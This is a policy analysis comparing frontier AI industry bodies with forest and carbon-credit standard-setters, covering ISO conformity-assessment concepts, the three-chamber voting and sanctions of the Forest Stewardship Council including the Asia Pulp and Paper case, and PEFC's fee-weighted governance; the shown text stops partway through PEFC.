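# Frontier AI industry bodies compared with sustainability standard-setters: who founded them, how they are designed and how they performed

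## What standard-setters do, and how to tell capture from credibility

A standard-setter is a body that writes rules others agree to follow. Some write technical rules, such as the dimensions of a shipping container, so that one company's equipment fits another's. Others write rules about how companies should treat forests, workers or the climate. Many of the latter are private bodies that cannot pass laws. Companies follow their rules voluntarily, usually because customers, investors or campaigners want proof of good behaviour.

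These private schemes multiplied after the United Nations' 1992 environment summit in Rio de Janeiro. Abbott (2012), in *Engaging the public and the private in global sustainability governance*, attributes their rise mainly to the inadequacies of negotiations between governments. In forestry, for example, governments tried repeatedly to agree a binding treaty and failed. Bernstein and Cashore, in *Non-state Global Governance*, add that even some prominent NGOs (non-governmental organisations, such as environmental charities) withdrew their support, fearing that a treaty would be worse than none. Voluntary labels for wood followed the failure of these negotiations.

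Standard container dimensions more or less enforce themselves, because a company that builds containers to an odd size loses business. But a company can save money by breaking a rule of conduct, for example by logging carelessly while its rivals log carefully. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international regulation, include this incentive in their definition of "regulatory standard-setting" in *Strengthening International Regulation through Transnational New Governance* (2009). The rules are voluntary, but the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating even though all do better if nobody cheats. A scheme that only publishes rules does not reduce the incentive to cheat.

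### The four jobs

Abbott and Snidal list the functions such a scheme can take on: making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions. In forestry and carbon markets, the work divides into four jobs: writing the rules, auditing companies against them, accrediting the auditors (checking and approving them), and punishing breaches.

A forest label on an oak plank depends on several organisations. A standard-setter writes the rules, including which areas a forest manager must leave unlogged. The forest manager hires a certification body, an auditing company that visits the forest, checks the records and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the auditing company is competent and applies the rules properly. After the plank leaves the forest, the sawmill and the wholesaler each need a chain-of-custody certificate,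 which shows that they keep certified wood apart from other wood or account for the mixture. If an auditor finds a breach, the certification body can set a deadline for fixing it, then suspend or withdraw the certificate. The forest manager can still log, but loses the label and any buyers who insist on it.

A carbon credit involves more steps. It represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project such as forest protection has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The standard-setter publishes a method for counting the tonnes. The project's developer uses it to estimate a baseline, meaning the emissions that would have occurred without the project. The developer must also show additionality, meaning that the reduction would not have happened without the money from credits. An accredited auditor checks the plan and, later, the results.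 The standard-setter then issues credits in a registry, a public ledger of serial numbers. A buyer, such as an airline, retires the credit so that nobody else can use it. If an error is found afterwards, the standard-setter can stop issuing credits or ask the project to make up the difference, but by then the airline may have told its passengers that their flight was carbon neutral.

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000:2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, distinguishes validation from verification. Validation confirms that a claim about the future is plausible, while verification confirms that a claim about the past is true. This distinction reveals a weakness in carbon credits, because an auditor can verify that a project's trees are still standing but cannot observe what would have happened to them without the project. If the method produces an inflated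 baseline, an honest auditor who follows it exactly will approve credits for emissions cuts that never happened. Better auditing alone will not fix this over-crediting, because the fault is in the method.

The four jobs need not belong to four organisations. ISO allows the owner of a scheme to be a government authority, a trade association or the auditing body itself. Some schemes leave jobs undone. In *International regulation without international government* (2010), Abbott and Snidal give the example of the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes standards for companies' sustainability reports but does not monitor, certify or enforce their use.

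### First, second and third parties

Who does the auditing matters as much as whether anyone does it. ISO sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing under assessment:

- First-party assessment is checking by the organisation that provides the product or is itself under assessment. An AI company that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities is making a first-party assessment.

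- Second-party assessment is checking by someone with a "user interest", such as a supermarket that audits the paper mill from which it buys.

- Third-party assessment is checking by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An independent auditing company that inspects a forest for a label is a third party.

ISO reserves the word "certification" for third-party statements. When a firm vouches for itself, ISO calls the result a "declaration".

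ISO counts an assessment as first-party if the firm being assessed controls the work, even when an outside consultant does it. This matters for developer safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do about them. Companies at first checked these frameworks themselves, but according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Whether those auditors count as third parties will depend on who controls their work.

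When members control a trade association, its checks on them look closer to first-party than second-party. People sometimes treat such an association as a second party because it has an interest in its members without being one of them. But ISO's examples of second parties are purchasers, consumer groups, regulators and others who represent users, whereas a trade association represents producers.

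ISO defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment, so an auditor can be a third party and still depend on its client for next year's fee.

### Seven cases

Four of the bodies in the table below work on forests or carbon. The other three cases concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

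| Case | Founded | Founders | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) | 1993 | Environmental NGOs, with timber companies and community groups | Forest certificates and a label for wood and paper |
| Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) | 1999 | European forest owners' associations | Endorsement of national forest schemes, and a label |
| Gold Standard | 2003 | WWF and other NGOs | Carbon credits |
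| Verra | 2007 | Business groups and The Climate Group, a non-profit | Carbon credits |
| Frontier Model Forum (FMF) | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Shared research and safety guidance |
| Developer safety frameworks | From 2023 | Individual AI companies | Each company's own safety policy |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |

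Verra's main programme is the Verified Carbon Standard, which Abbott says was developed by the International Emissions Trading Association, the World Economic Forum, the World Business Council for Sustainable Development and The Climate Group. Li Jia names the FMF's four founders in a 2026 report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

SAFA is still a plan. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The timetable comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news outlet The Information (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, but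 that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers.

The seven cases differ most usefully on four points.

- Membership: who may join, and what joining entitles them to. ISO separates a "member", who helps to develop or approve the rules, from a "participant", who only operates under them. A company can hold a certificate for years without having any say in the standard.

- Funding: who pays, and whether the income grows with the number of firms, certificates or credits that the body approves.

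- Civil-society voice: the power of NGOs, unions, Indigenous peoples and affected communities, from being consulted to being able to block a decision. The FSC's three chambers, groups of members with a fixed share of the votes, are one way to provide it.

- Enforcement: what happens to a firm that breaks a rule, and who decides.

### Why founders might matter

In *The Governance Triangle* (2009), Abbott and Snidal proposed mapping schemes by who runs them. The triangle's corners stand for states, firms and NGOs, and a scheme's position depends on how large a part each plays in running it. One actor dominates each of the three corner zones, two actors share control in each of three more, and all three have a significant part in the seventh, in the middle. *Sustainability governance of the Danish bioeconomy* applies the triangle with zones that run from ordinary law at the states' corner to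 self-regulation at the firms' corner.

On this map, Gold Standard would start near the NGO corner and the FSC between NGOs and firms. PEFC, Verra and the three AI cases would start at or near the firms' corner. SAFA has already moved. Stan reports that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, which would have placed it between firms and the state. They went ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

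The map shows who takes part in a scheme, but not how well the scheme works. Abbott's 2012 article is more useful for linking the two. He argues that business brings money, expertise and managerial authority, but that its self-regulatory standards are typically less demanding than those of civil society or public authorities. NGOs are independent of business, but they have fewer resources and it is not always clear whom they represent. They must also offer firms enough benefit to make joining worthwhile, so a strict scheme is under pressure to weaken its standards from the start.

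Business has two further advantages in Abbott's account. The first, which he calls "go-it-alone power", is that firms can set up a scheme themselves and can answer a strict standard with a moderate alternative. The second, "inclusion power", is that others find it hard to run an effective scheme without firms in it. Some of the scholars he cites go further and argue that even in joint schemes, business offsets the influence of the environmental side. If they are right, who founded a scheme may matter less than it seems.

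An NGO cannot fine a timber company, so the authority of an NGO scheme must come from elsewhere. In the best-known account, *Governing through Markets* (2004), Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom locate it in the supply chain. Campaigners press a large retailer to stock certified wood, the retailer passes the demand to its suppliers, and forest owners then have a commercial reason to accept rules that no government imposed. Meidinger, in *Beyond Westphalia*, calls such programmes "market-leveraged" and finds that they resemble state regulation. The authority lasts only while the people along the chain accept the scheme as a proper source of rules. A milder rival label can therefore undermine a strict scheme, because forest owners lose their commercial reason to follow the strict rules if the retailer will accept the milder label.

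Testing any of this is complicated because founders write the first rules on voting and money, and those rules may outlast the founders' own influence. A difference between NGO-founded and industry-founded bodies could come from their voting rules rather than from who founded them, and an industry body could in principle adopt the better rules.

### Capture, credibility and reputation

Capture means that a body's rules or enforcement serve the firms it covers at the expense of its stated purpose. Nobody can observe this directly, but it leaves indirect evidence.

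The clearest sign of capture is a rule that the body loosened because firms asked. Loosening alone proves little, since a body may drop a requirement that turned out to be useless. The change is more suspicious if firms asked for it, outsiders objected, and the body offered no evidence that the looser rule would still serve its purpose.

Rare sanctions are also a warning sign of capture, but an ambiguous one, because a body whose members all behave well has nobody to punish. If journalists, researchers or NGOs keep finding breaches independently and the certificates stay in force, good behaviour does not explain why sanctions are rare.

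It also matters whether anyone outside the industry can block a decision. This is weaker evidence, because if outsiders cannot block decisions, firms could bend the rules but may not have done so. For a young body with few decisions on record, however, it may be the only evidence there is.

Credibility is a separate matter. A scheme is credible if its claims hold when outsiders test them. Researchers can compare satellite images of a protected forest with images of similar unprotected forest to estimate how much clearing the project prevented, then compare that estimate with the credits issued. An outside laboratory can repeat an AI developer's safety tests, or compare what the developer did before a release with what its policy promised. Such tests need a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, access to the data or the model, and a tester with no stake in the result. Until someone tests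 a claim, it is neither credible nor discredited, and many claims about AI safety are likely to be in that position.

A standard-setter captured by industry can still make true claims. A label that certifies only that loggers obeyed the law might pass every test of its accuracy, while the industry makes sure that it never covers more. A body free of industry influence can also adopt a bad counting method in good faith and issue credits whose claims are false.

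Reputation, meaning how far people trust a body, is easier to measure than either, since market share, endorsements and surveys all give some idea of it. It is a poor substitute, mainly because buyers cannot see what they are buying. A shopper buying wood cannot inspect the forest it came from. In the carbon market, both buyer and seller may be content with a generous count of credits, since the seller gets more of them and the buyer pays less for each.

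Standard-setters must also justify themselves to the audiences whose support they seek. *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative* (Dingwerth 2017) starts from this point and finds that newer schemes rely less on the claim to be democratic. A scheme can thus gain acceptance by choosing a justification that suits its audience better, without any change in the forests it certifies. A famous NGO among the founders can win trust before the scheme has certified anything. Following a code of good practice, such as those of ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes, shows that a body has sound procedures but does not test its results. Abbott and Snidal similarly argue that endorsements from international organisations cannot make up for structural weaknesses in a private scheme.

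Reputation can also understate a body's credibility. A body that publishes its audit reports and gives critics a vote also gives them material for bad press, so it may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

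## The Forest Stewardship Council: founded by NGOs, governed by three chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) writes rules for managing forests and tracing certified wood, and licenses the label on finished products. It grew out of consultations that began in America in 1990, two years before the Rio summit. In Britain, meanwhile, activists were boycotting companies that sold tropical timber, and the conservation group WWF recruited some of these companies into a partnership, the 1995 Group. Its members found that they needed an outside body to define good forestry and verify where their wood came from. After 18 months of consultation in ten countries, an assembly in Toronto founded the FSC in 1993. Environmental NGOs, including WWF and Greenpeace, led the effort, joined by timber companies and community groups.

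The founders thus let business in from the start. They relied on the voting system to keep it from taking over.

### How the chambers vote

Members join as individuals or organisations and apply to one of three chambers. Timber companies and retailers belong in the economic chamber, trade unions and community groups in the social chamber, and conservation groups in the environmental chamber. According to FSC US, the American branch, each chamber holds a third of the votes, split equally between a sub-chamber for the global North and one for the global South. Each of the six sub-chambers therefore has 16.7% of all votes. Within a sub-chamber, organisations together hold 90% of the vote and individuals 10%.

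These shares stay the same however many members join. Suppose 50 organisations belong to the northern half of the economic chamber. Together they have 90% of its 16.7%, or 15% of all votes, so each has 0.3%. If 50 sawmills join them, the organisations still have 15% in total, but each has only 0.15%. The timber industry therefore cannot outvote the NGOs by signing up more companies. It could gain votes by getting friendly organisations into the social or environmental chamber, so the rules on which chamber a member belongs to matter nearly as much as the shares.

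The General Assembly of members is the FSC's highest authority and meets about every three years. One member proposes a motion and two more second it. Under the rules of procedure that the FSC issued for its 2025 Assembly, a motion passes only if it meets three conditions:

- Quorum: members with more than 50% of the voting power in each chamber cast a vote.

- Chamber majorities: more than half of the votes in each chamber are in favour.

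- Overall majority: two thirds of all votes are in favour.

Members who abstain count towards the quorum but not towards the majorities. If turnout is equal, the overall result is the average of the three chambers' results, as in these invented examples:

| Economic | Social | Environmental | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 95% | 90% | 76.7% | Fails, because the economic chamber blocks it |
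| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails, because it misses two thirds |
| 51% | 51% | 98% | 66.7% | Passes, barely |

The first motion fails, despite having more than three quarters of all votes, because one chamber's support is only 45%. It would also fail if that chamber were the environmental one. The second motion has a majority in every chamber, but the majorities are too small. With equal turnout, the three percentages must each be above 50 and add up to at least 200, so if two chambers are barely in favour, the third must be almost unanimous.

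Half of the votes in one chamber, or a sixth of all votes, is enough to stop a motion. The southern members of the social chamber could block one if they all voted against it. If turnout is low and the members taking part hold barely more than half of a chamber's voting power, a quarter of that chamber's votes can block a motion, which is about a twelfth of the FSC's total.

The environmental and social chambers can each veto a decision, which gives their members more power than consultation would. But the economic chamber has the same veto, so existing rules are equally hard to change whether companies want to weaken a strict rule or NGOs want to close a loophole.

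The thresholds also force members to bargain early. A sponsor who waits until the debate to find out what the other chambers want will probably lose. For the 2025 Assembly, members had to submit motions by 31 January, nine months ahead. During the Assembly week, each chamber could select only one motion for amendment, and the new text needed the support of at least ten members from every chamber. Neither the board nor the secretariat can modify a motion after it passes. If it proves unworkable, the board must report this to the members, so a badly drafted motion can cause problems for years.

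### The 2025 General Assembly

The Assembly met in Panama City from 26 to 31 October 2025. Three of its motions concerned the distribution of power within the FSC. Motion 1 would have adjusted the voting percentages of individual and organisational members. Motion 3 set criteria for assigning new members to chambers. Motion 5 would have created a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples.

Only Motion 3 is on the list of 16 approved motions that the FSC published afterwards. Interholco's *FSC General Assembly adopts motion to update Intact Forest Landscape conservation* (2025), an account by a certified logging company that took part, gives reasons why Motions 1 and 5 failed. Members considered Motion 1 too substantial a change to make without broader consultation. On Motion 5, they expressed strong support for Indigenous rights but worried that another chamber would make the system more complex.

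Motion 5 failed even though it had an opening on the agenda. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed to exempt it, alone among motions, from the ban on new submissions during the week. The voting system was probably the larger obstacle. A chamber of their own would have given Indigenous members a veto, if the existing thresholds applied to it. With four equal chambers, each of the three existing ones would have dropped from a third of the votes to a quarter. The motion needed a majority in all three, so it could pass only if the groups that stood to lose influence agreed. Motion 1 had a similar problem, because organisations hold 90% of the votes and any proposal to change that share is put to the same vote.

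Indigenous groups did gain from the Panama meeting, where members approved Motion 37 on making certification easier for Indigenous peoples. This helps them use the label but gives them no more power over the rules. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, who chairs the FSC Indigenous Foundation, had asked for more, calling for stronger Indigenous membership "not as charity, but as justice" in a session described in FSC's *Justice not charity*.

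Outsiders cannot easily learn more from these votes. The FSC's public report on the Assembly gives no vote shares, and only members can see the full details of motions on the FSC's *Motions Outcomes* page. The totals are also unclear. Interholco counted 34 motions debated and 15 approved, while one version of the FSC's report gives 36 motions and another gives 42.

The missing vote shares matter most for the motions about the FSC's own checks. Interholco lists transparency, auditor oversight and remedy for past harm among the subjects of motions that failed. It would be evidence of capture if the economic chamber blocked these motions against the wishes of the other two, but not if all three chambers thought them badly drafted. The FSC could settle the question by publishing each chamber's results.

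### A decade of argument over intact forests

Motion 45, on intact forest landscapes (large areas of forest without roads or settlements), attracted the most attention in Panama. Its history shows how slowly the chambers can move.

In 2014 members approved a motion to protect intact forest. According to ATIBT's *FSC GA* (2025), the FSC then required certified companies to set aside 80% of the intact forest in their concessions, the areas that governments lease to them for logging. ATIBT, a tropical timber trade association critical of the rule, argues that some companies would have had to stop logging on more than half of their land, and that some gave up certification. A 2017 motion called for regional studies of the rule's effects, and a 2022 motion opened the way for a full revision. Eleven years after the first motion, Motion 45 replaced the fixed percentage with "outcome-based" management,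 in which each region sets its own approach and monitors indicators such as biodiversity and human pressure.

Joeri Zwerts, a biologist at Utrecht University and an individual member of the environmental chamber, sponsored the motion. In Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, he describes six months of talks with Indigenous peoples, trade unions, governments and WWF, followed by further changes to the motion during the Assembly. He argues that governments have already designated these areas for logging, so if a certified company stays out, an uncertified company or an illegal logger will go in. Both the university and ATIBT say the motion passed by an overwhelming majority.

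Companies disliked the strict rule and lobbied for the more flexible one, so its adoption might look like capture from outside. But WWF also supported the motion, which could not have passed without a majority in the environmental chamber. Supporters also had evidence from the regional studies, which found that certified areas contained only 0.6% to 7% of the intact forest in the surrounding landscapes, so even perfect compliance would have protected little of it.

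An auditor can check on a map whether a company has set aside 80% of an area, but the indicators that will replace this figure under the new approach still have to be developed in pilot projects. If they turn out vague, companies will have gained access to more forest without having to show much in return.

### Suspending a certificate, expelling a company

Certification bodies, rather than the FSC itself, audit every certificate at least once a year. An accreditation body, Assurance Services International (ASI), audits the certification bodies. ASI makes at least one office visit and one field visit to each certification body every year. A forest manager may have up to a year to correct a minor breach, but a serious breach calls for immediate action.

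A company that loses its certificate must stop selling its wood as certified and tell its certified customers in writing within three days. When the investigative NGO Earthsight questioned the FSC about repeated traceability problems at a company called Samise, the FSC replied that it would work with the certification body and, where appropriate, ASI to verify the evidence. It added that Samise's certification had ended as of 24 March 2026.

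Suspension has a gap, because it applies only to the certificate in question. A corporate group could run one model forest with a label on its wood and clear-cut another forest under a different company name. The FSC's answer is the Policy for Association, which it adopted in 2009. FSC's *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy* explains that a company that signs the licence for the FSC trademark commits its entire corporate group to avoid six destructive activities, anywhere in the group's forestry operations:

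- illegal logging or trade in illegal wood

- violating traditional or human rights

- violating workers' basic rights

- destroying forests of high conservation value

- converting large areas of natural forest to plantations or other uses

- introducing genetically modified trees

If any part of the group breaks this commitment, the FSC may impose its heaviest sanction and "disassociate" from the whole group, which ends the group's certificates and its right to use the label.

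### Asia Pulp and Paper

The FSC's longest-running disassociation began before the policy existed. In October 2007, the FSC cut its ties with Asia Pulp and Paper (APP), the main paper business of the Indonesian conglomerate Sinar Mas, after evidence of large-scale deforestation and land conflicts with local communities. With no policy to cite, the board argued that association with APP would threaten the goodwill invested in the FSC's name (FSC, *Forest Stewardship Council dissociates with Asia Pulp and Paper*, 2007).

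APP wanted to return to the FSC, and the FSC's *APP Domtar FAQs* (2025) dates their dialogue to 2013. For another decade the FSC had no general procedure for readmitting a company, but it now has the Remedy Framework. According to Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that also certifies forests, a company must first assess the harm it caused, then engage with the people affected, and then restore the forest or compensate for the damage. An independent verifier checks each stage. In May 2024, APP signed an agreement to begin the process. According to the FSC's case page, *Asia Pulp and Paper (APP)*, the group becomes eligible for certification only after the verifier confirms that it has completed the whole process.

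Before APP could get far in the remedy process, the FSC had to work out who owned it. Paper Excellence, now called Domtar, had bought up much of the North American paper industry. Its owner was Jackson Wijaya, the grandson of Sinar Mas's founder. For years APP and Paper Excellence denied belonging to one group. In June 2024 the FSC announced that outside lawyers had found no "relationship of control" between them (*Investigation Report finds no corporate control*, 2024). Five months later a filing to European regulators confirmed that they had the same beneficial owner, according to Mongabay's *Pulp and paper giant APP moves closer to regaining FSC stamp* (2025). In January 2025 Wijaya became APP's sole owner as well as Domtar's. The FSC suspended the remedy process and commissioned a legal review.

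If the review finds that APP and Domtar are one corporate group, Domtar's certificates, which cover more than 7 million hectares of forest, are at risk. Certified companies pay the FSC fees, so the FSC is deciding a case in which a strict ruling could reduce its income and lose it one of its largest participants.

In July 2025 the FSC let APP resume before the review had finished. It argued that APP would have to repair its past harm whatever the lawyers concluded, and that waiting would hurt the communities owed a remedy. It also said that people at a forum in Jakarta the month before had called for faster progress. Forest Peoples Programme, a British campaign group that attended, disputed this account and pointed to written statements from the forum that asked for a pause. Forest Peoples Programme also said the FSC was contradicting itself by claiming to have "sufficient information" to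 proceed while it was still paying lawyers to find out what the change of ownership meant.

Forest Peoples Programme has the stronger argument, at least on the order of events. The boundary of the corporate group determines which companies must take part in the remedy, so it makes sense to settle that boundary first. But the FSC's concern about delay is also valid, because by then some communities had been waiting since before 2007.

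Meanwhile, conflict over land continued. Mongabay reported that in May 2025 eight excavators from an APP subsidiary flattened thousands of oil palms on disputed land in the Sumatran village of Lubuk Mandarsah. The company denied carrying out evictions and said it was clearing forest area. The FSC said the subsidiary was under a moratorium until the conflict was resolved, and that a breach could end APP's remedy process. Rights groups wanted independent verification of the moratorium and a safe way for villagers to report violations.

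The assessments on which any remedy depends present a similar difficulty. Mongabay's *Hope and frustration as Indonesia pilots FSC's logging remedy framework* (2025) describes a dispute over a report by Forest Peoples Programme on five Indonesian communities that no assessor had visited. The FSC's representative called the report "a bit anecdotal" because it relied on limited interviews, and said it did not prove that the communities had been wrongly excluded. If an assessment leaves out a village, though, nobody will calculate what the company owes that village.

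Motion 28 at the Panama Assembly sought stronger oversight of these remedies. Purwadi Soeprihanto, who runs the Indonesian association of forest concession holders, publicly urged members to reject new requirements. He argued that they would hinder a procedure that already works (Soeprihanto, 2025, *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress*). The motion did not pass.

APP was still outside the FSC in 2026, in the nineteenth year of its disassociation. According to the FSC's page on the case, the verifier has yet to approve APP's procedures for handling complaints and obtaining communities' consent. The FSC has promised to publish a summary of the legal review but has not given a date. Separately, the Singapore Environment Council restricted APP's use of its green label in October 2026, after links emerged between three of APP's wood suppliers and Indonesian fires that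 sent haze over Singapore, according to CNA's *Indonesian firm APP says green label restrictions are not a suspension* (2026).

The FSC has been firmer with another Indonesian paper group, APRIL, which is also trying to end a disassociation. It suspended APRIL's remedy process in September 2025 after a violent incident at a company called Toba Pulp Lestari. APRIL supplied an independent investigation and a plan to prevent a repeat, and on 3 June 2026 the FSC accepted that it had met the conditions. But the FSC kept the suspension in force. A few days earlier, APRIL had announced plans to buy wood from companies that had reportedly cleared natural forest after 2020, the FSC's cut-off date.

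The FSC has much less leverage over companies than a government does. In November 2026 Indonesia revoked an APRIL subsidiary's permit for 338,536 hectares of forest, as MET Magazine's *Indonesia Revokes Forestry Licence for APRIL Group's RAPP in Riau* reports. The FSC can only withhold its label, and both APP and APRIL have run large businesses for years without it.

### When outsiders checked

The FSC's record on illegal timber includes a serious failure in Romania. In 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency, an NGO, published evidence that the Austrian company Holzindustrie Schweighofer, which held FSC chain-of-custody certificates, was buying illegally cut logs there. WWF filed a complaint, and a panel of experts appointed by the FSC found that the company had handled illegal timber and recommended disassociation. The FSC's board instead put Schweighofer on probation in December 2016,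 then disassociated from it in February 2017.

The panel did its job, but the annual audits had not exposed the problem and the board was at first unwilling to apply the remedy. Both are worrying for the label's credibility. Such cases can escape auditors partly because each auditor examines only one company's books. If a sawmill sells more certified wood than its suppliers delivered, the discrepancy may show up only when someone compares their records with the sawmill's. FSC's *Motions Outcome* page for the previous Assembly includes a proposal for tracking volumes across the whole system. In Panama, members approved Motion 30, a "roadmap" for digital volume control, which is still some way from a working system.

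Greenpeace International, one of the founders, let its membership lapse in 2018. It argued that the FSC applied its standards inconsistently, especially in countries with weak governance and high levels of corruption, and that it could no longer be confident the label alone protected forests. The FSC said it regretted the decision. Some national Greenpeace offices stayed on as members.

A founder's departure damages a body's reputation, but it is only indirect evidence about the forests. Greenpeace International's departure also did not change the balance between the chambers, because the environmental chamber kept its third of the votes and its remaining members divided Greenpeace International's portion among themselves. If the strictest members are the most likely to leave, the chamber may have become more willing to compromise.

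Zwerts, Sterck, Verweij and colleagues tested the effects of certification more directly in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (*Nature*, 2024). They placed camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified, and collected 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species. The cameras recorded mammals more often in the certified concessions, with the greatest differences for animals heavier than 10 kilograms and for threatened species such as forest elephants and gorillas. Uncertified concessions had proportionally more rodents and other small animals.

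The likely explanation is hunting. Logging roads let hunters reach animals deep in the forest, and certified companies close old roads and restrict the transport of wild meat. The study compared different concessions rather than the same ones before and after certification, so part of the difference may have existed beforehand, since companies with better-protected forests may find it easier to get a certificate. Even so, 14 concessions is a large sample for this kind of research, and the difference was concentrated in the animals that hunters prefer, as one would expect if the rules worked.

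Zwerts cited his findings from the study in support of Motion 45. They suggest that certified logging is better for large mammals than uncertified logging, but they do not show that it is as good as leaving a forest alone, and the article gives priority to keeping unlogged forests intact. The case for the motion therefore depends on whether someone else would log the area if the certified company did not.

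Evidence on deforestation is less encouraging. *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no statistically significant effect of FSC certification on deforestation in Mexico. The study tracked individual forest management units over time and compared the change in deforestation in units that gained certification with the change in units that did not. This controls for fixed differences between the groups, such as better soil or a more remote location.

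Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak had found more favourable results in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (2015). They matched villages near certified and uncertified logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, and compared how they changed between 2000 and 2008. Certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and villagers' dependence on firewood by a third. But it had no significant effect on fires, and certified forests developed more small gaps in their tree cover.

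The two countries may differ because certification had less to change in Mexico. If the forest managers who apply for a certificate were already preserving their forests, certification cannot reduce how much they clear. The label on their wood would then be accurate, but the FSC would not be the reason the forests were still standing.

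## PEFC: the forest owners' alternative to the FSC

Much of Europe's forest belongs to families rather than large companies. In Sweden, for example, some 330,000 private owners hold half of the productive forest. Many small owners thought the FSC's certificates suited companies with far more land. On 30 June 1999, forest owners' organisations from 12 European countries founded their own label, Pan European Forest Certification. After countries such as Canada and Australia joined, it changed its name in 2003 to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC).

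One objection to the existing system was its cost. According to PEFC (2019), certification in the 1990s served owners of huge areas, who could afford it, and shut out millions of small, family and community owners, who could not. In a 2014 telephone survey in Sweden, most of the small owners who gave a figure had paid a one-off charge for certification, averaging about €1,900. Södra, a Swedish association of forest owners, paid an extra 10 kronor, roughly €1, for each cubic metre of certified wood. At that rate, an owner would have to sell about 1,700 cubic metres to recover the average charge.

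PEFC's remedy was group certification, in which many small owners share one certificate and split the cost of audits and paperwork. By the end of 2018, PEFC had more than 750,000 certified forest owners.

The founders also objected to uniform rules. PEFC argues that forests, traditions and the size of holdings vary so much between countries that "one size does not fit all". It adds that small owners had no joint representation in the 1990s, when governments were negotiating what sustainable forestry meant.

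The founders' own reasons leave out a commercial motive, which is that owners who write the rules can avoid expensive requirements. The objection about cost is also weaker now that the FSC has a separate category of certificates for small or lightly managed forests. The number of these certificates grew by 21% to 606, according to FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### How PEFC endorses a national scheme

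PEFC's national members write forest standards for their own countries, and PEFC decides whether each standard meets a common international benchmark. The benchmark has included the core labour conventions of the International Labour Organization since 2001.

PEFC France began the latest revision of its rules in 2021. It set up a forum of 117 stakeholders, divided into chambers for economic, environmental and social interests. The forum worked on the text for nearly two years, and several environmental NGOs took part, including France Nature Environnement and Canopée. The forum approved the draft in May 2023, and PEFC France's general assembly approved it in June. An independent assessor then examined it, and the new rules took effect in April 2025, according to WWF France's *Analyse des évolutions 2025 des référentiels de certification des forêts françaises* (2026).

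At the international level, a panel of experts and PEFC's board review the assessor's report before the members vote on whether to endorse the scheme. Every scheme must be reassessed after five years.

PEFC leaves accreditation to national bodies, whereas the FSC relies on ASI for all countries. In Sweden, the national accreditation authority, Swedac, approves the auditors who issue PEFC certificates. Swedac's independence from PEFC is an advantage, but PEFC must rely on many separate authorities to keep auditors equally strict.

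### Votes follow fees

PEFC's highest authority is its General Assembly, which has two kinds of voting member. National members have between one and seven votes each, depending on their membership fees. International stakeholder members, a category PEFC created after a review in 2008, have one vote each. Under the statutes, as PEFC (2018) quotes them, the board's composition should reflect the diversity of members' "annual cutting categories", which refer to timber harvest.

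Minutes from PEFC (2024) record 142 eligible votes in May of that year. The 33 stakeholder members had about 23% of them, and the 56 national members shared the rest. No member can block a decision alone, since even a member with seven votes has only 5% of the total. The national members together could pass a decision without the stakeholder members, even if it needed a two-thirds majority.

At the international level, PEFC has no equivalent of the FSC's environmental chamber, which has a veto. None of the stakeholder members listed by PEFC (2025) is an environmental campaign group. Nearly all are companies or trade associations, and the exceptions include an international federation of building and wood workers' unions and RECOFTC, which promotes community forestry.

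Forest owners have something closer to a veto, because PEFC requires every national member to have the support of its country's forest owners. PEFC says in *Our Board of Directors* that "no single stakeholder or stakeholder group can become too powerful". This is true of single members, but hard to reconcile with a rule that makes one group's support a condition of membership.

The board is meant to be more diverse than the Assembly. Its election rules list conservation organisations, unions and Indigenous communities among the interests it should reflect, but this is an aim rather than a requirement. In 2024 the nominations committee looked for an environmental NGO from Africa to fill a seat, but received no suitable nominations. The committee then widened the search to the southern hemisphere and proposed Gustavo Andrés Zurita, whom the Assembly elected.

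PEFC reports its votes more openly than the FSC, which published no vote shares for its Panama Assembly. PEFC's minutes give the number of votes for each decision and name the members who abstained. They record five decisions in May 2024, with no votes against any of them. Members may have settled their differences beforehand, and PEFC's harshest critics are probably not members.

### Complaints from NGOs, and a suspension

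Greenpeace International wrote in 2014 that PEFC and similar schemes lacked "robust requirements to protect social and ecological values". Earthsight, the NGO that questioned the FSC about Samise, accused PEFC of certifying one of Indonesia's worst deforesters. The case involved 22,000 hectares of natural forest in orangutan habitat in Borneo. Other NGOs object to PEFC's design, arguing that if each country writes its own standard, safeguards will be weakest where the forest industry is strongest.

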